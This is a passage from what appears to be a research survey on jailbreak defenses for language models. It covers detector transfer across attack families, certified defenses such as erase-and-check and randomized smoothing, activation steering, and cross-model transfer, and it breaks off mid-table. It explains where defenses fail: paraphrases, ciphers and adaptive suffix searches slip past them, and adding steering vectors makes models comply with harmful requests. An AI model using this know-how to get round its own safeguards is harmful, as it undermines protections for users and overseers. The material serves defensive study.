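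The table also shows a more serious problem. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost no attacks. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the original SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% of them at 7.6%. Nearly identical prompts get nearly identical scores, so they cross the threshold together. Such a family behaves more like one example than 500, and a trivial change can flip its detection rate from 0% to 100%. On Mistral, changing only which reference prompts MTK used moved SAA detection between these extremes.

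MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 varied widely between attack families. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it ranged from 3.4% for requests in Zulu to 96.3% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had reported a mean AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on the same model, with so little variation between attacks that the family seemed to make no difference.

Measured detection rates also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. With thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, MTK flagged 12–27% of real users' harmless messages. On Llama-2, resetting the threshold on real messages cut MTK's average detection rate from 96.5% to 57.0%. Held-out scores measured against curated benchmark prompts are likely to be too high for the same reason.

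These results make AttentionSwitch's success with plain requests look less typical. Tehabsim and colleagues also trained a simple probe on MTK's reference prompts, which include no jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it detected 19% to 42% of jailbreaks, depending on the model. The two tests measure different things, since a model can refuse an attack without a detector flagging it. But they suggest that learning from plain requests is enough for some defenses and far from enough for others.

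### Adding the missing family

The same study measured something close to the gap g. It replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with either other ordinary harmful requests or SAA-style prompts that weren't in the test set, and reset the threshold in each case.

| Model | SAA detected, ordinary references | SAA detected, SAA-style references | Other 11 families, ordinary references | Other 11 families, SAA-style references |
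|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On three of the models, the gap for SAA is at least 70 percentage points, so SAA is clearly a separate attack class for MTK. On Mistral, adding examples of SAA didn't improve detection of SAA and severely worsened detection of everything else. A fix for one family can therefore make detection of other families worse, and a developer who tests only the family that prompted the fix would miss this.

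### Whether attacks of one type fall to the same detector

If a taxonomy's types are good classes, one defense should do about equally well against every attack within a type. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attacks into seven types by their main mechanism. They warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defenses. Their types can be compared with MTK's detection rates from *Beyond AUROC*, again at a false positive rate of about 5%:

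| Attack | Type | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Written by another language model | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| TAP | Written by another language model | 80% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| GCG | Search guided by the model's internal signals | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | Search guided by the model's internal signals | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| DrAttack | Human-designed strategy | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
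| PAP (GPT-4 version) | Human-designed strategy | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |

PAIR and TAP have similar detection rates on every model, which supports treating them as one class. GCG and AutoDAN belong to the same type, but on Mistral the detector caught 88% of one and 11% of the other. AutoDAN's rate on Mistral is closest to that of DrAttack, which belongs to a different type and splits a request into pieces. The likely reason is that GCG and AutoDAN produce very different text despite sharing a search method, and the detector processes only the text. Some of these rates are imprecise because the test had only 50 TAP prompts, 44 PAP prompts and, on Llama-2, 42 GCG prompts.

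Windowed perplexity detects stretches of improbable text, without using activations. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while the detectors based on the model's internals caught almost none. But it averaged only 9–17% over all twelve families, because most jailbreaks read like ordinary text. The useful attack classes therefore differ by detector, and for a perplexity filter they are "fluent" and "garbled". A developer running both kinds of detector would cover more families than with either alone, although their false positives would partly add up.

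### Splitting by date

To hold out a family, a researcher has to decide what the families are, and the result depends on that decision. Holding out one suffix search while training on four others makes the test much easier than holding out all five. The researcher can avoid the decision by training on attacks published before some date and testing on those published after it.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) uses later attacks in this way to test a specific idea about why transfer happens. Its hypothesis is that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of techniques, or "skills", from earlier ones. The researchers used language models to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a smaller dictionary s₁, …, s_n. They then tried to express later attacks in terms of earlier skills:

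a ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n,

where a is a numerical representation of a skill in the new attack and most of the weights w are zero. A few earlier skills were usually enough to explain a new attack, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. The researchers also trained models on varied combinations of skills. This made the models more resistant to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, while over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills helped more than adding more examples of the same ones.

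On this view, an attack class is everything an attacker can build from a given set of skills. This definition could be useful because a developer could list a few dozen skills but not the millions of combinations that Timm and colleagues counted. Training on combinations also addresses a problem that Wei and colleagues found, in which techniques succeeded together on requests where each had failed alone.

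But a dictionary of skills can explain an attack without helping to stop it. If the skills are broad enough ("disguise the request", "add a fictional setting"), they will describe almost any future jailbreak, including those that a fix misses. The training results are better evidence for the hypothesis than the dictionary because they measure whether the models resist attacks.

Splitting by date is closer to a developer's real situation, in which the next attack might come from an old family, a new one or a mixture. It also captures some of the attackers' adaptation to existing defenses. But the resulting score is harder to interpret. Suppose 18% of new attacks use new techniques, which is about the share that extended Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, and a detector catches 20% of these and 95% of the others. Its score on a date split would be

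0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 20% ≈ 81%,

which looks respectable and conceals a near-total failure on new techniques. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal it.

Splitting attacks by date can also leak information, because a model released after an attack became public may already have had safety training against it, even if the researcher's own training data stop earlier. For a clean split, the cutoff has to apply to the underlying model as well as to the defense. Splits by attack family have the same problem, which is harder to rule out because developers rarely disclose which attacks they trained against.

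## Classes with a proof: certified defenses

Leaving an attack family out of training tests a defense on a sample of unfamiliar attacks. A certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that the defense holds against every attack in a precisely defined set, including attacks nobody has written yet. A developer can obtain a certificate without collecting any attacks, so every attack in the set is effectively held out.

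The set must be defined precisely because the proof has to cover all of its members. "A harmful request followed by up to 20 extra tokens" is precise enough, since anyone who has the original request can check membership by counting the added tokens. "Role-play" is too vague, because people can disagree about whether a prompt contains it and nobody can list all its forms.

### Optimized suffixes and erase-and-check

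The first certificates for jailbreaks dealt mainly with optimized suffixes, the strings that searches such as GCG add to a request. A suffix can be as short as 20 tokens, and the same one may work on many requests and several models.

Most of these suffixes look like gibberish, so a simple defense is to block improbable text. A perplexity filter uses a language model to estimate the probability p of each token given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

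perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. This works only as long as attackers use improbable text, and newer search methods produce suffixes that read naturally.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the suffix looks like. Their defense, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels text as harmful or harmless and a maximum erase length d. It works as follows:

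1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter labeled any version harmful.

Let F(x) be 1 if the filter labels x harmful and 0 otherwise, and let E(x) be 1 if erase-and-check blocks x. For a set of harmful requests P and any suffix α of at most d tokens, the theorem is

average of E(P + α) ≥ average of F(P).

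The proof is short. Erasing exactly as many tokens as the suffix contains leaves the original request P. Since the suffix has at most d tokens, P is one of the versions the defense checks. If the filter labels P harmful, the defense blocks the prompt.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the suffix or how much they know about the defense. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover all of them.

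To find the certified accuracy, a developer only has to measure the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues got 92% on 520 requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller text classifier, they got 100% on 120 requests, after training and tuning it on another 400 from the same collection. Without erasing, the DistilBERT filter has no such guarantee, and 20-token suffixes found with GCG cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

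In the theorem, the attacker chooses the suffix but not the request. An attacker who rewords the request until the filter misses it doesn't need a suffix, and the 92% figure doesn't apply to requests chosen this way. The certificate extends the filter's accuracy on plain requests to the same requests with a suffix, but it can't make the filter better at recognizing harm.

Llama 2's answers vary between runs, so 92% is an average for a single attempt, and an attacker who keeps trying may do better. DistilBERT always gives the same answer to the same text, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack on it.

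### The effect on harmless prompts

Checking more versions of a prompt creates more chances to block it by mistake. With d = 20, the filter checks 21 versions. If each check independently wrongly flagged harmless text 1% of the time, the defense would block about 19% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99²¹).

Independence is unrealistic because the versions share most of their words. A filter that correctly labels a question about solar energy as harmless will probably do the same after the last few words are removed. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the false positive rate at d = 20 was only about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. They had also prepared both filters for fragments, by instructing Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short and incomplete and by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training.

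These prompts were easy, though. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as economic theory and Halloween folklore, and they averaged about 15 tokens. Erasing 15 tokens from a prompt of that length leaves nothing, so many had fewer than 21 versions to check. Longer prompts on subjects closer to the prohibited ones would be a harder test.

Some false positives would remain even with a perfect filter. "How do I build a bomb shelter" is harmless, but erasing the last word leaves "How do I build a bomb", which the filter should block. Any defense with a certificate for the shorter question has to block the longer one too, because the longer one is a harmful request followed by a short suffix. The certified class is defined by form, so it includes some prompts that aren't attacks.

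### Text added in other places

An attacker might put the extra text in the middle of the request instead. To cover this, the defense erases every possible block of up to d consecutive tokens, wherever it starts. One of these blocks is exactly the inserted text, so the same proof works. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the request, the defense has to try every subset of up to d tokens. The number of checks rises steeply, as these calculations for a 100-token prompt show:

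| What the attacker can add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two such blocks | About 1.3 million |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | About 1.3 billion |

Certified accuracy is 92% or 100% in every row, but the running time and the false positive rate vary. On the short test prompts, DistilBERT covered one block of up to 30 tokens in about 0.3 seconds and let 98.3% of harmless prompts through. Covering two scattered tokens took about as long, but covering six took 28 seconds. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy on harmless prompts and running time became much worse when the single block could be longer than 12 tokens.

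A developer can save time by checking only some of the shortened versions, but then the proof no longer holds. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of them, they still detected more than 90% of GCG suffix attacks. The original request would be among the checked versions only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged versions that still had part of the suffix or were missing a few words of the request. But Kumar and colleagues had optimized these suffixes against the filter alone. An attack optimized against the whole defense might do better, and no proof rules that out.

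### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a more general way to get a certificate, and researchers first developed it for images. The defense makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and combines the results. For text, it might mask, replace or delete random tokens. If f is a detector that gives 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, the smoothed detector is

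g(x) = average of f(z) over random copies z of x,

and the defense blocks x if g(x) is above a threshold τ.

The certificate works because similar inputs can produce identical copies. Suppose the defense masks each token with probability β and an attacker replaces d tokens of x to get x′. With probability βᵈ, the masks hide all the replaced tokens, and the detector gets the same copy it could have gotten from x. In every other case, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the detector misses the attack. This gives

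g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ),

a bound that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. It weakens quickly as d grows. Even if the detector catches every copy of the original request and the defense masks 90% of tokens, the guaranteed score is 0.59 after 5 replacements and 0.12 after 20.

Masking more tokens strengthens the guarantee but hides more of the request. In *CR-UTP* (2024), Lou, Liang and colleagues point out that a majority vote needs all r of the attacker's tokens to be masked at the same time in more than half of the votes, so the masking rate must exceed the r-th root of 0.5. That threshold is 50% for one token, 71% for two and 96.6% for 20. At 96.6%, a 16-token request would have about half a token visible on average. They studied ordinary classification tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

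Smoothing is also weaker than erase-and-check against suffixes when both use the same shortened prompts. Kumar and colleagues analyzed a version that blocks a prompt only if the filter labels most of its shortened versions harmful. With d = 20 and an 11-token suffix, 11 of the 21 versions still contain part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. The majority vote can therefore guarantee protection against at most 10 tokens, half as many as erase-and-check. The limit is often lower still, because a harmful request soon stops looking harmful when the defense cuts off its end. If the filter labels s versions of the original request harmful, the longest suffix that the vote could cover is

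min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋).

Erase-and-check can reject a prompt based on a single harmful label because it guards only against mistaking a harmful prompt for a harmless one. Kumar and colleagues reason that nobody would disguise a harmless prompt as harmful just to get a refusal. This seems right for a chatbot user, but someone who controls part of a document the model reads might want the model to refuse.

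*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM, which applies smoothing to the language model itself. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, collects the model's answers and returns one that agrees with the majority. Its guarantee assumes k-instability, meaning that an attack suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. The guarantee then follows from ordinary probability. For example, if each altered copy had an independent 80% chance of breaking the suffix, at least six of ten copies would be safe about 97% of the time.

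The weak point is k, because a developer can estimate it for known suffixes on a particular model but can't guarantee that the next suffix will be as fragile. Whether an attack belongs to SmoothLLM's class depends on how the model responds to altered versions of the attack, as well as on the text of the prompt. This makes membership much harder to verify in advance than it is for erase-and-check, where it depends on the text alone.

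### How far current certificates reach

Newer certificates usually include a radius, the largest number of changes for which the guarantee holds on a given input. Chen and colleagues improved the radius by replacing tokens with random ones instead of masking them and by calculating the worst case more exactly.

The calculation treats the worst case as a knapsack problem. Each possible copy z has a weight, its probability under the original input, and a value, its probability under the attacked input. The detector's measured score g(x) is the total weight of the copies it labels harmful. The calculation selects copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight until their weights add up to g(x). Their total value is the lowest score that any detector with the same g(x) could have after the attack. No method can guarantee a higher score without more information about the detector.

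With this method, a GPT-4o detector had an average radius of 2.02 tokens when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere. A Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix. Both figures are well below the 20 tokens of a typical GCG suffix, so these certificates don't even cover the attack that prompted much of this research.

In *AdaptDel* (2025), Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues certify edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Their defense randomly deletes words, which is enough to cover all three kinds of edit because two similar texts can shrink to the same remaining words. A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others, so they raise the rate for longer texts. For a text of |x| words, the rate is

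max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|),

so a long text keeps about k words on average, and p_min is the lowest rate allowed.

They tested this and a tuned version on reviews, spam and unreliable news, but not on jailbreaks. In the main comparison, the best average radius was just under 1 word for Yelp reviews, 2.9 for film reviews, 10.7 for news and 12.4 for spam. Accuracy on unaltered Yelp reviews fell from 69% to 57%, while spam detection lost only about one percentage point. Raising the minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95% increased the average radius to 1.4 words for Yelp and 4.3 for film reviews, but lowered accuracy on Yelp to 48%.

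Spam is an easy case because the average message has 228 words and the signs of spam are probably spread throughout. Deleting 90% of the words still leaves about 23. Deleting 90% of a typical 16-token harmful request would leave fewer than two tokens, so radii like these are unlikely to carry over to jailbreaks.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to attackers who change text and an image together. Separate certificates for the text and the image can't just be combined, because each assumes the other input stays the same. Both kinds of change lower the same score, so an attacker who stays within both certificates' limits may still push it below the threshold. The main test used 400 memes whose text and image were each harmless alone but unsafe together.

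The joint certificate covers both changes at once. The size of an image change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

| What the certificate covers | Average image radius | Average suffix radius |
|---|---|---|
| Image changes only | 3.99 | None |
| Suffix changes only | None | 3.26 tokens |
| Both together | 3.76 | 3.07 tokens |

The image radius in the bottom row accounts for a one-token suffix. Covering both inputs weakens the guarantee only slightly in this setting, but much more when the attacker can change text anywhere, where the average text radius fell from 1.02 tokens to 0.33. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a larger radius would include many harmless prompts.

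These averages cover only 100 of the memes, those for which at least one method could certify more than zero. Certified accuracy was close to zero for suffixes of five or more tokens. Adding more noise increased the average radius but certified fewer examples. The defense certified 82% of examples with an average radius of 2.29 tokens when it replaced 10% of suffix tokens, and 41% with an average of 8 tokens when it replaced all of them. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a high-end data-center chip, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

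Delattre and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in setting the threshold τ to 0.000046, so the defense blocks an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its altered copies looks harmful. A low threshold increases the certified radius because an attacker has to fool the detector on almost every copy. But a harmless input also has to look harmless in almost every copy, even after random words have replaced some of its own. A certified radius is therefore hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

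### Attacks outside the certified sets

Robey compared how well SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter defend against GCG's suffixes and PAIR's ordinary-language prompts, using 100 harmful requests and a separate model as the judge. The GCG suffixes came from attacks on Vicuna, an open model, so the GPT rows for GCG measure how well the suffixes transfer from Vicuna to GPT.

| Model | Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
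|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 25% | 40% |

On Vicuna, the perplexity filter cut GCG's success by 95% and PAIR's by only 8%. The false positive rate is the same for both attacks because the filter is the same, so "optimized suffixes" is an informative class for this defense. The gap is smaller for SmoothLLM, which cut GCG's success by 91% and PAIR's by 56%. GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, since both defenses stopped most of the PAIR attacks there. The GPT-4 results are weak evidence about GCG, which had only four successes without a defense.

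Robey built all the attacks against undefended models, so even the GCG rows may be too favorable. Chen and colleagues ran a stronger search against Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter. The search succeeded 8% of the time when it wasn't designed to evade the filter. When it was, it succeeded 88% of the time with the same budget and 99% with a larger one. Optimized suffixes can therefore stop being a good class for a perplexity filter once attackers adapt, whereas erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't weaken when attackers change their search.

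SmoothLLM held up better against the stronger search, and models still refused 62–68% of the requests. Chen and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because random changes make it harder for a search to find suffixes that work. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound. For smoothed defenses, these bounds are still far apart.

Paraphrases are far outside these sets. For example, "How do I open a lock without its key?" and "My key is lost. What else works on this door?" are requests for much the same help, but the only word they share is "key", which is in a different position in each. The edit distance between them is 10 words (nine replacements and one insertion), which is more than the length of the original question. A cipher that changes every letter would change all nine words, for a distance of 9.

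Extending the radius to 9 or 10 words wouldn't solve the problem, because any nine-word prompt is at most nine replacements away from any other. A defense with a radius of 9 for this question would have to block every nine-word prompt. For short requests, an edit radius large enough to include paraphrases also includes almost everything else of a similar length.

The erase-and-check certificate also doesn't cover paraphrases and encodings, because the defense only removes text, and removing text can't turn a paraphrase or an encoding back into the original request. The filter might still recognize a paraphrase as harmful, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

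A class based on semantic equivalence would fit these attacks better, but nobody has a definition of meaning exact enough for a proof. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. It is a poor substitute, even when the certified set is large. Their median certified set for spam contained more than 10⁷⁰ texts, but a thorough paraphrase of the message would still usually be outside it.

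A defense could in principle be certified against some encodings. A simple letter substitution, for example, leaves the pattern of repeated letters unchanged. Suppose a filter first rewrites every text so that the first letter becomes A, the next new letter becomes B, and so on. All 26! encodings of a request would then become identical, so the filter would treat them the same way. Its accuracy on plain requests rewritten like this would be its certified accuracy against every such cipher. The filter would still have to recognize harm in what is effectively a cryptogram, and the proof wouldn't cover Base64 or translation into Welsh.

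### Whether the certified classes are useful

The main objection to certificates is that they don't cover the attacks that attackers use. Most of the techniques in earlier sections (role-play, persuasion, ciphers, gradual escalation) change far more than a few tokens or don't leave the original request intact. Attackers also have little reason to stay inside a certified set, because switching from suffixes to ordinary language saves time and money. Against Vicuna, PAIR, which uses ordinary language, needed an average of 34 seconds and about 3 cents to find a jailbreak, while GCG, which uses suffixes, ran for 1.8 hours on a data-center chip.

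Defenders of certificates can reply that these are the only classes for which transfer is guaranteed. Every other result in this report so far depends on the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attack could overturn it. A proof also covers attackers who choose the worst member of a class, because it holds for every member. If erase-and-check uses DistilBERT with d = 20, the developer doesn't need to test more suffixes of up to 20 tokens on the requests that the filter already catches.

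Both points are correct, but the objection matters more for a developer trying to stop jailbreaks in general. An attacker who can reword a request for a few cents loses little when suffixes stop working. The reply matters more for stopping people who copy attacks instead of creating them. A single optimized suffix can work on many requests, so someone can publish it for others to paste into their own prompts. Erase-and-check would stop this copying for all suffixes within its limit, as long as the filter recognizes the underlying requests as harmful. Checking for suffixes alone takes only 21 runs of a small classifier per prompt.

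## Grouping by what happens inside the model

A certificate covers attacks whose text is similar. But attacks with very different text may change a model's activations in the same way, and reversing that change could stop all of them. A developer can test this by measuring the change that one kind of attack causes, undoing it, and checking which other attacks stop working.

### Computing a direction and using it

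A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Let h(x) be the point for the last token of prompt x at one chosen layer. To find the effect of an attack τ, run n harmful requests through the model with and without the attack, and average the differences:

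v = (1/n) · Σ [h(τ(P)) − h(P)].

Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, so the topic mostly cancels out and v represents what the attack adds. Researchers call v a jailbreak vector.

Here is an invented example in which h(x) has only two numbers and the model refuses whenever the first number is at least 3:

| Request | Plain | With attack A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (−3, 2) |
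| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) |

The average difference is v = (−3, 2). Suppose a new prompt with attack A lands at (1, 4), where the model would comply. Subtracting v while the model runs moves it to (4, 2), and the model refuses. Adding v to a plain request at (4, 1) moves it to (1, 3), so the model complies even though the prompt contains no attack. Changing a model's behavior this way is called steering.

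Now suppose attack B shifts activations by (−2, −1). It moves a plain request from (4, 1) to (2, 0), and the model complies. Subtracting attack A's vector gives (5, −2), which the model refuses, so a fix computed from A also stops B. The usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For A and B it is about 0.5. The vectors differ a lot, but both lower the number that controls refusal.

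### One attack's vector against the others

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tried this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* on four small open models, with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Most of the types came from Wei and colleagues. Ball and colleagues added requests split into pieces and suffixes found with GCG, among others, but included no Base64, ROT13 or multi-turn attacks. They computed vectors only for the types that worked reasonably often, which left 12 to 14 per model.

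In a map of the activation differences, prompts of the same type formed clear clusters. Even the GCG prompts did, although each had a different unreadable suffix. On the two Vicuna models, related types, such as those that impose style rules, were also near each other. This fits a grouping by surface form. But the vectors of different types also pointed in partly similar directions, with cosine similarities that were all positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would have similarities close to 0.

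Clusters and similarities are only correlations. The activations might reflect only the format of a prompt and have no effect on whether the model refuses. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

Ball and colleagues did this with 20 successful attacks of each type, none of which they had used to compute that type's vector. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted each one in turn. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over all types:

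| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of style | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not computed |
| An "evil" persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Distracting extra requests | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| A titled encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
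| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Each average includes the 20 attacks of the vector's own type, out of 240 to 280 in total. Even if every vector had stopped all 20, no more than about 15% of the other attacks would have succeeded. The random vector, which is the fair comparison, stopped 29–43% of attacks, partly by garbling the answers. The jailbreak vectors stopped far more, and the model usually refused directly.

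This is strong evidence that the vectors transfer between classes defined by surface form. They also worked across the two failure mechanisms described by Wei and colleagues. Refusal suppression exploits competing objectives and the encyclopedia article exploits mismatched generalization, but a vector from either one stopped most attacks of both kinds.

Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. On Vicuna 13B, 34–83% of the requests then succeeded, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector. So the vectors have a causal effect on refusal in both directions.

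It is less clear that the attacks work in the same way. In the invented example, anything that raises the first number stops both attacks, whatever else they do to the model. To look for a shared mechanism, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks moved activations away from this direction, as if the request seemed less harmful. But the size of the shift didn't match how often a jailbreak succeeded. For example, the "evil" persona barely reduced apparent harmfulness on Qwen 14B but still worked on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

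The steering test used only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. This gap is serious because Ball and colleagues also made a model refuse harmless questions by adding the harmfulness direction. If subtracting a jailbreak vector has a similar effect, a developer who did it for every message would block many harmless requests.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

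Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the activations at the end of a prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed. The simplest probe computes

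p = sigmoid(w · x + b),

where x is the activations, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function turns the total into a probability. This probe can use only one direction. The others were small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns.

When training and testing used the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half the attempts in the data had succeeded. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. On four of the models, average accuracy on the omitted method was 41–64%, depending on the probe. It was 74–79% on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

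The 50% line is a poor baseline for these held-out scores because each held-out set seems to contain all 300 attempts with one method, and on some models most of those attempts failed. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The actual probes scored 55–64%. They may still have ranked the attempts sensibly but used the wrong threshold for the new method, which was part of the problem with the entropy detector's held-out scores. Either way, a developer who relied on such a probe would often be misled about which attempts succeeded.

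Kirch and colleagues also tested whether the patterns that the probes had learned affect behavior. They adjusted the model's activations until a probe's prediction changed, and kept the changes small enough to preserve the model's general knowledge. Without these changes, the model complied with 21% of 100 plain harmful requests. With a small neural network as the probe, compliance rose to 41% when they pushed the activations toward predicted success and fell to 5% when they pushed toward predicted failure. With the one-direction probe, it rose to 28% and fell to 15%. So the patterns do affect behavior, and a single direction doesn't capture all of them. But because the requests weren't disguised, the experiment doesn't establish that adjusting activations this way would stop a held-out attack method.

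Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit distinct features, though they add that a universal feature might still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because stopping an attack and predicting its success are different tasks. In the invented example, every successful prompt with attack A has a second number of at least 3, and no plain request does. A probe trained on these prompts could learn that a second number of at least 3 means success and classify them all correctly. It would miss attack B, which lowers the second number, even though subtracting A's vector stops B. The two attacks can change refusal in the same way while affecting the rest of the activations differently.

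This would make "all jailbreaks" a reasonable class for a fix that pushes the model back toward refusal, at least among the types Ball and colleagues tested. A detector would need narrower classes.

This explanation is untested, because the two studies share no models and used different collections of attacks.

### Whether the class exists in another model

A developer who finds a useful class in one model will want to reuse it in the next, but the vector itself usually won't carry over. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two simple networks. The first turns an input x into activations φ(x) and then into an output w · φ(x). The second computes the same output from a rotated version of those activations, so any attack on the input works equally well on both. But adding the same vector δ to both networks' activations usually changes their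 outputs by different amounts, w · δ in the first and w · Qδ in the second, where Q is the rotation.

For a random rotation in H dimensions, the most effective δ for the first network is as likely to have the opposite effect on the second as the intended one, so its average effect there is zero. The size of the effect is typically about √(2/(πH)) of its size on the first network, or about 1% when H = 4,096.

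Real models differ by more than a rotation, but Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in them. They attacked language models with learned input vectors that don't correspond to any words. The attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, whose activations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, where the similarity was above 0.9. A developer may be able to keep a vector after light fine-tuning, but should compute a new one for a new base model.

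The text of a jailbreak often does work on several models, and Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked when this happens. They ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open models. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's activations. The similarity is the share of neighbor pairs that the two models have in common:

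similarity = (pairs in both models) / (pairs in either model).

Rotating the activations doesn't change which prompts are neighbors, so this measure avoids the problem with comparing vectors directly. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

That is a correlation, and similar models may also have had similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues increased the similarity deliberately. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, and included the first model's own refusals in the training data so that it would stay safe. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Cross-model transfer increased in all three pairs tested, even though the training data included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. This is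 causal evidence that the imitation training increases transfer, but slightly weaker evidence that similarity does, because the training may have changed other things too.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 collections of training data, with three separate pretraining runs per collection. Each run yielded two models, which went through the same safety training in different random orders. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between models.

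| What the two models share | Correlation | Best attack template stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Data only | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | Not compared here |

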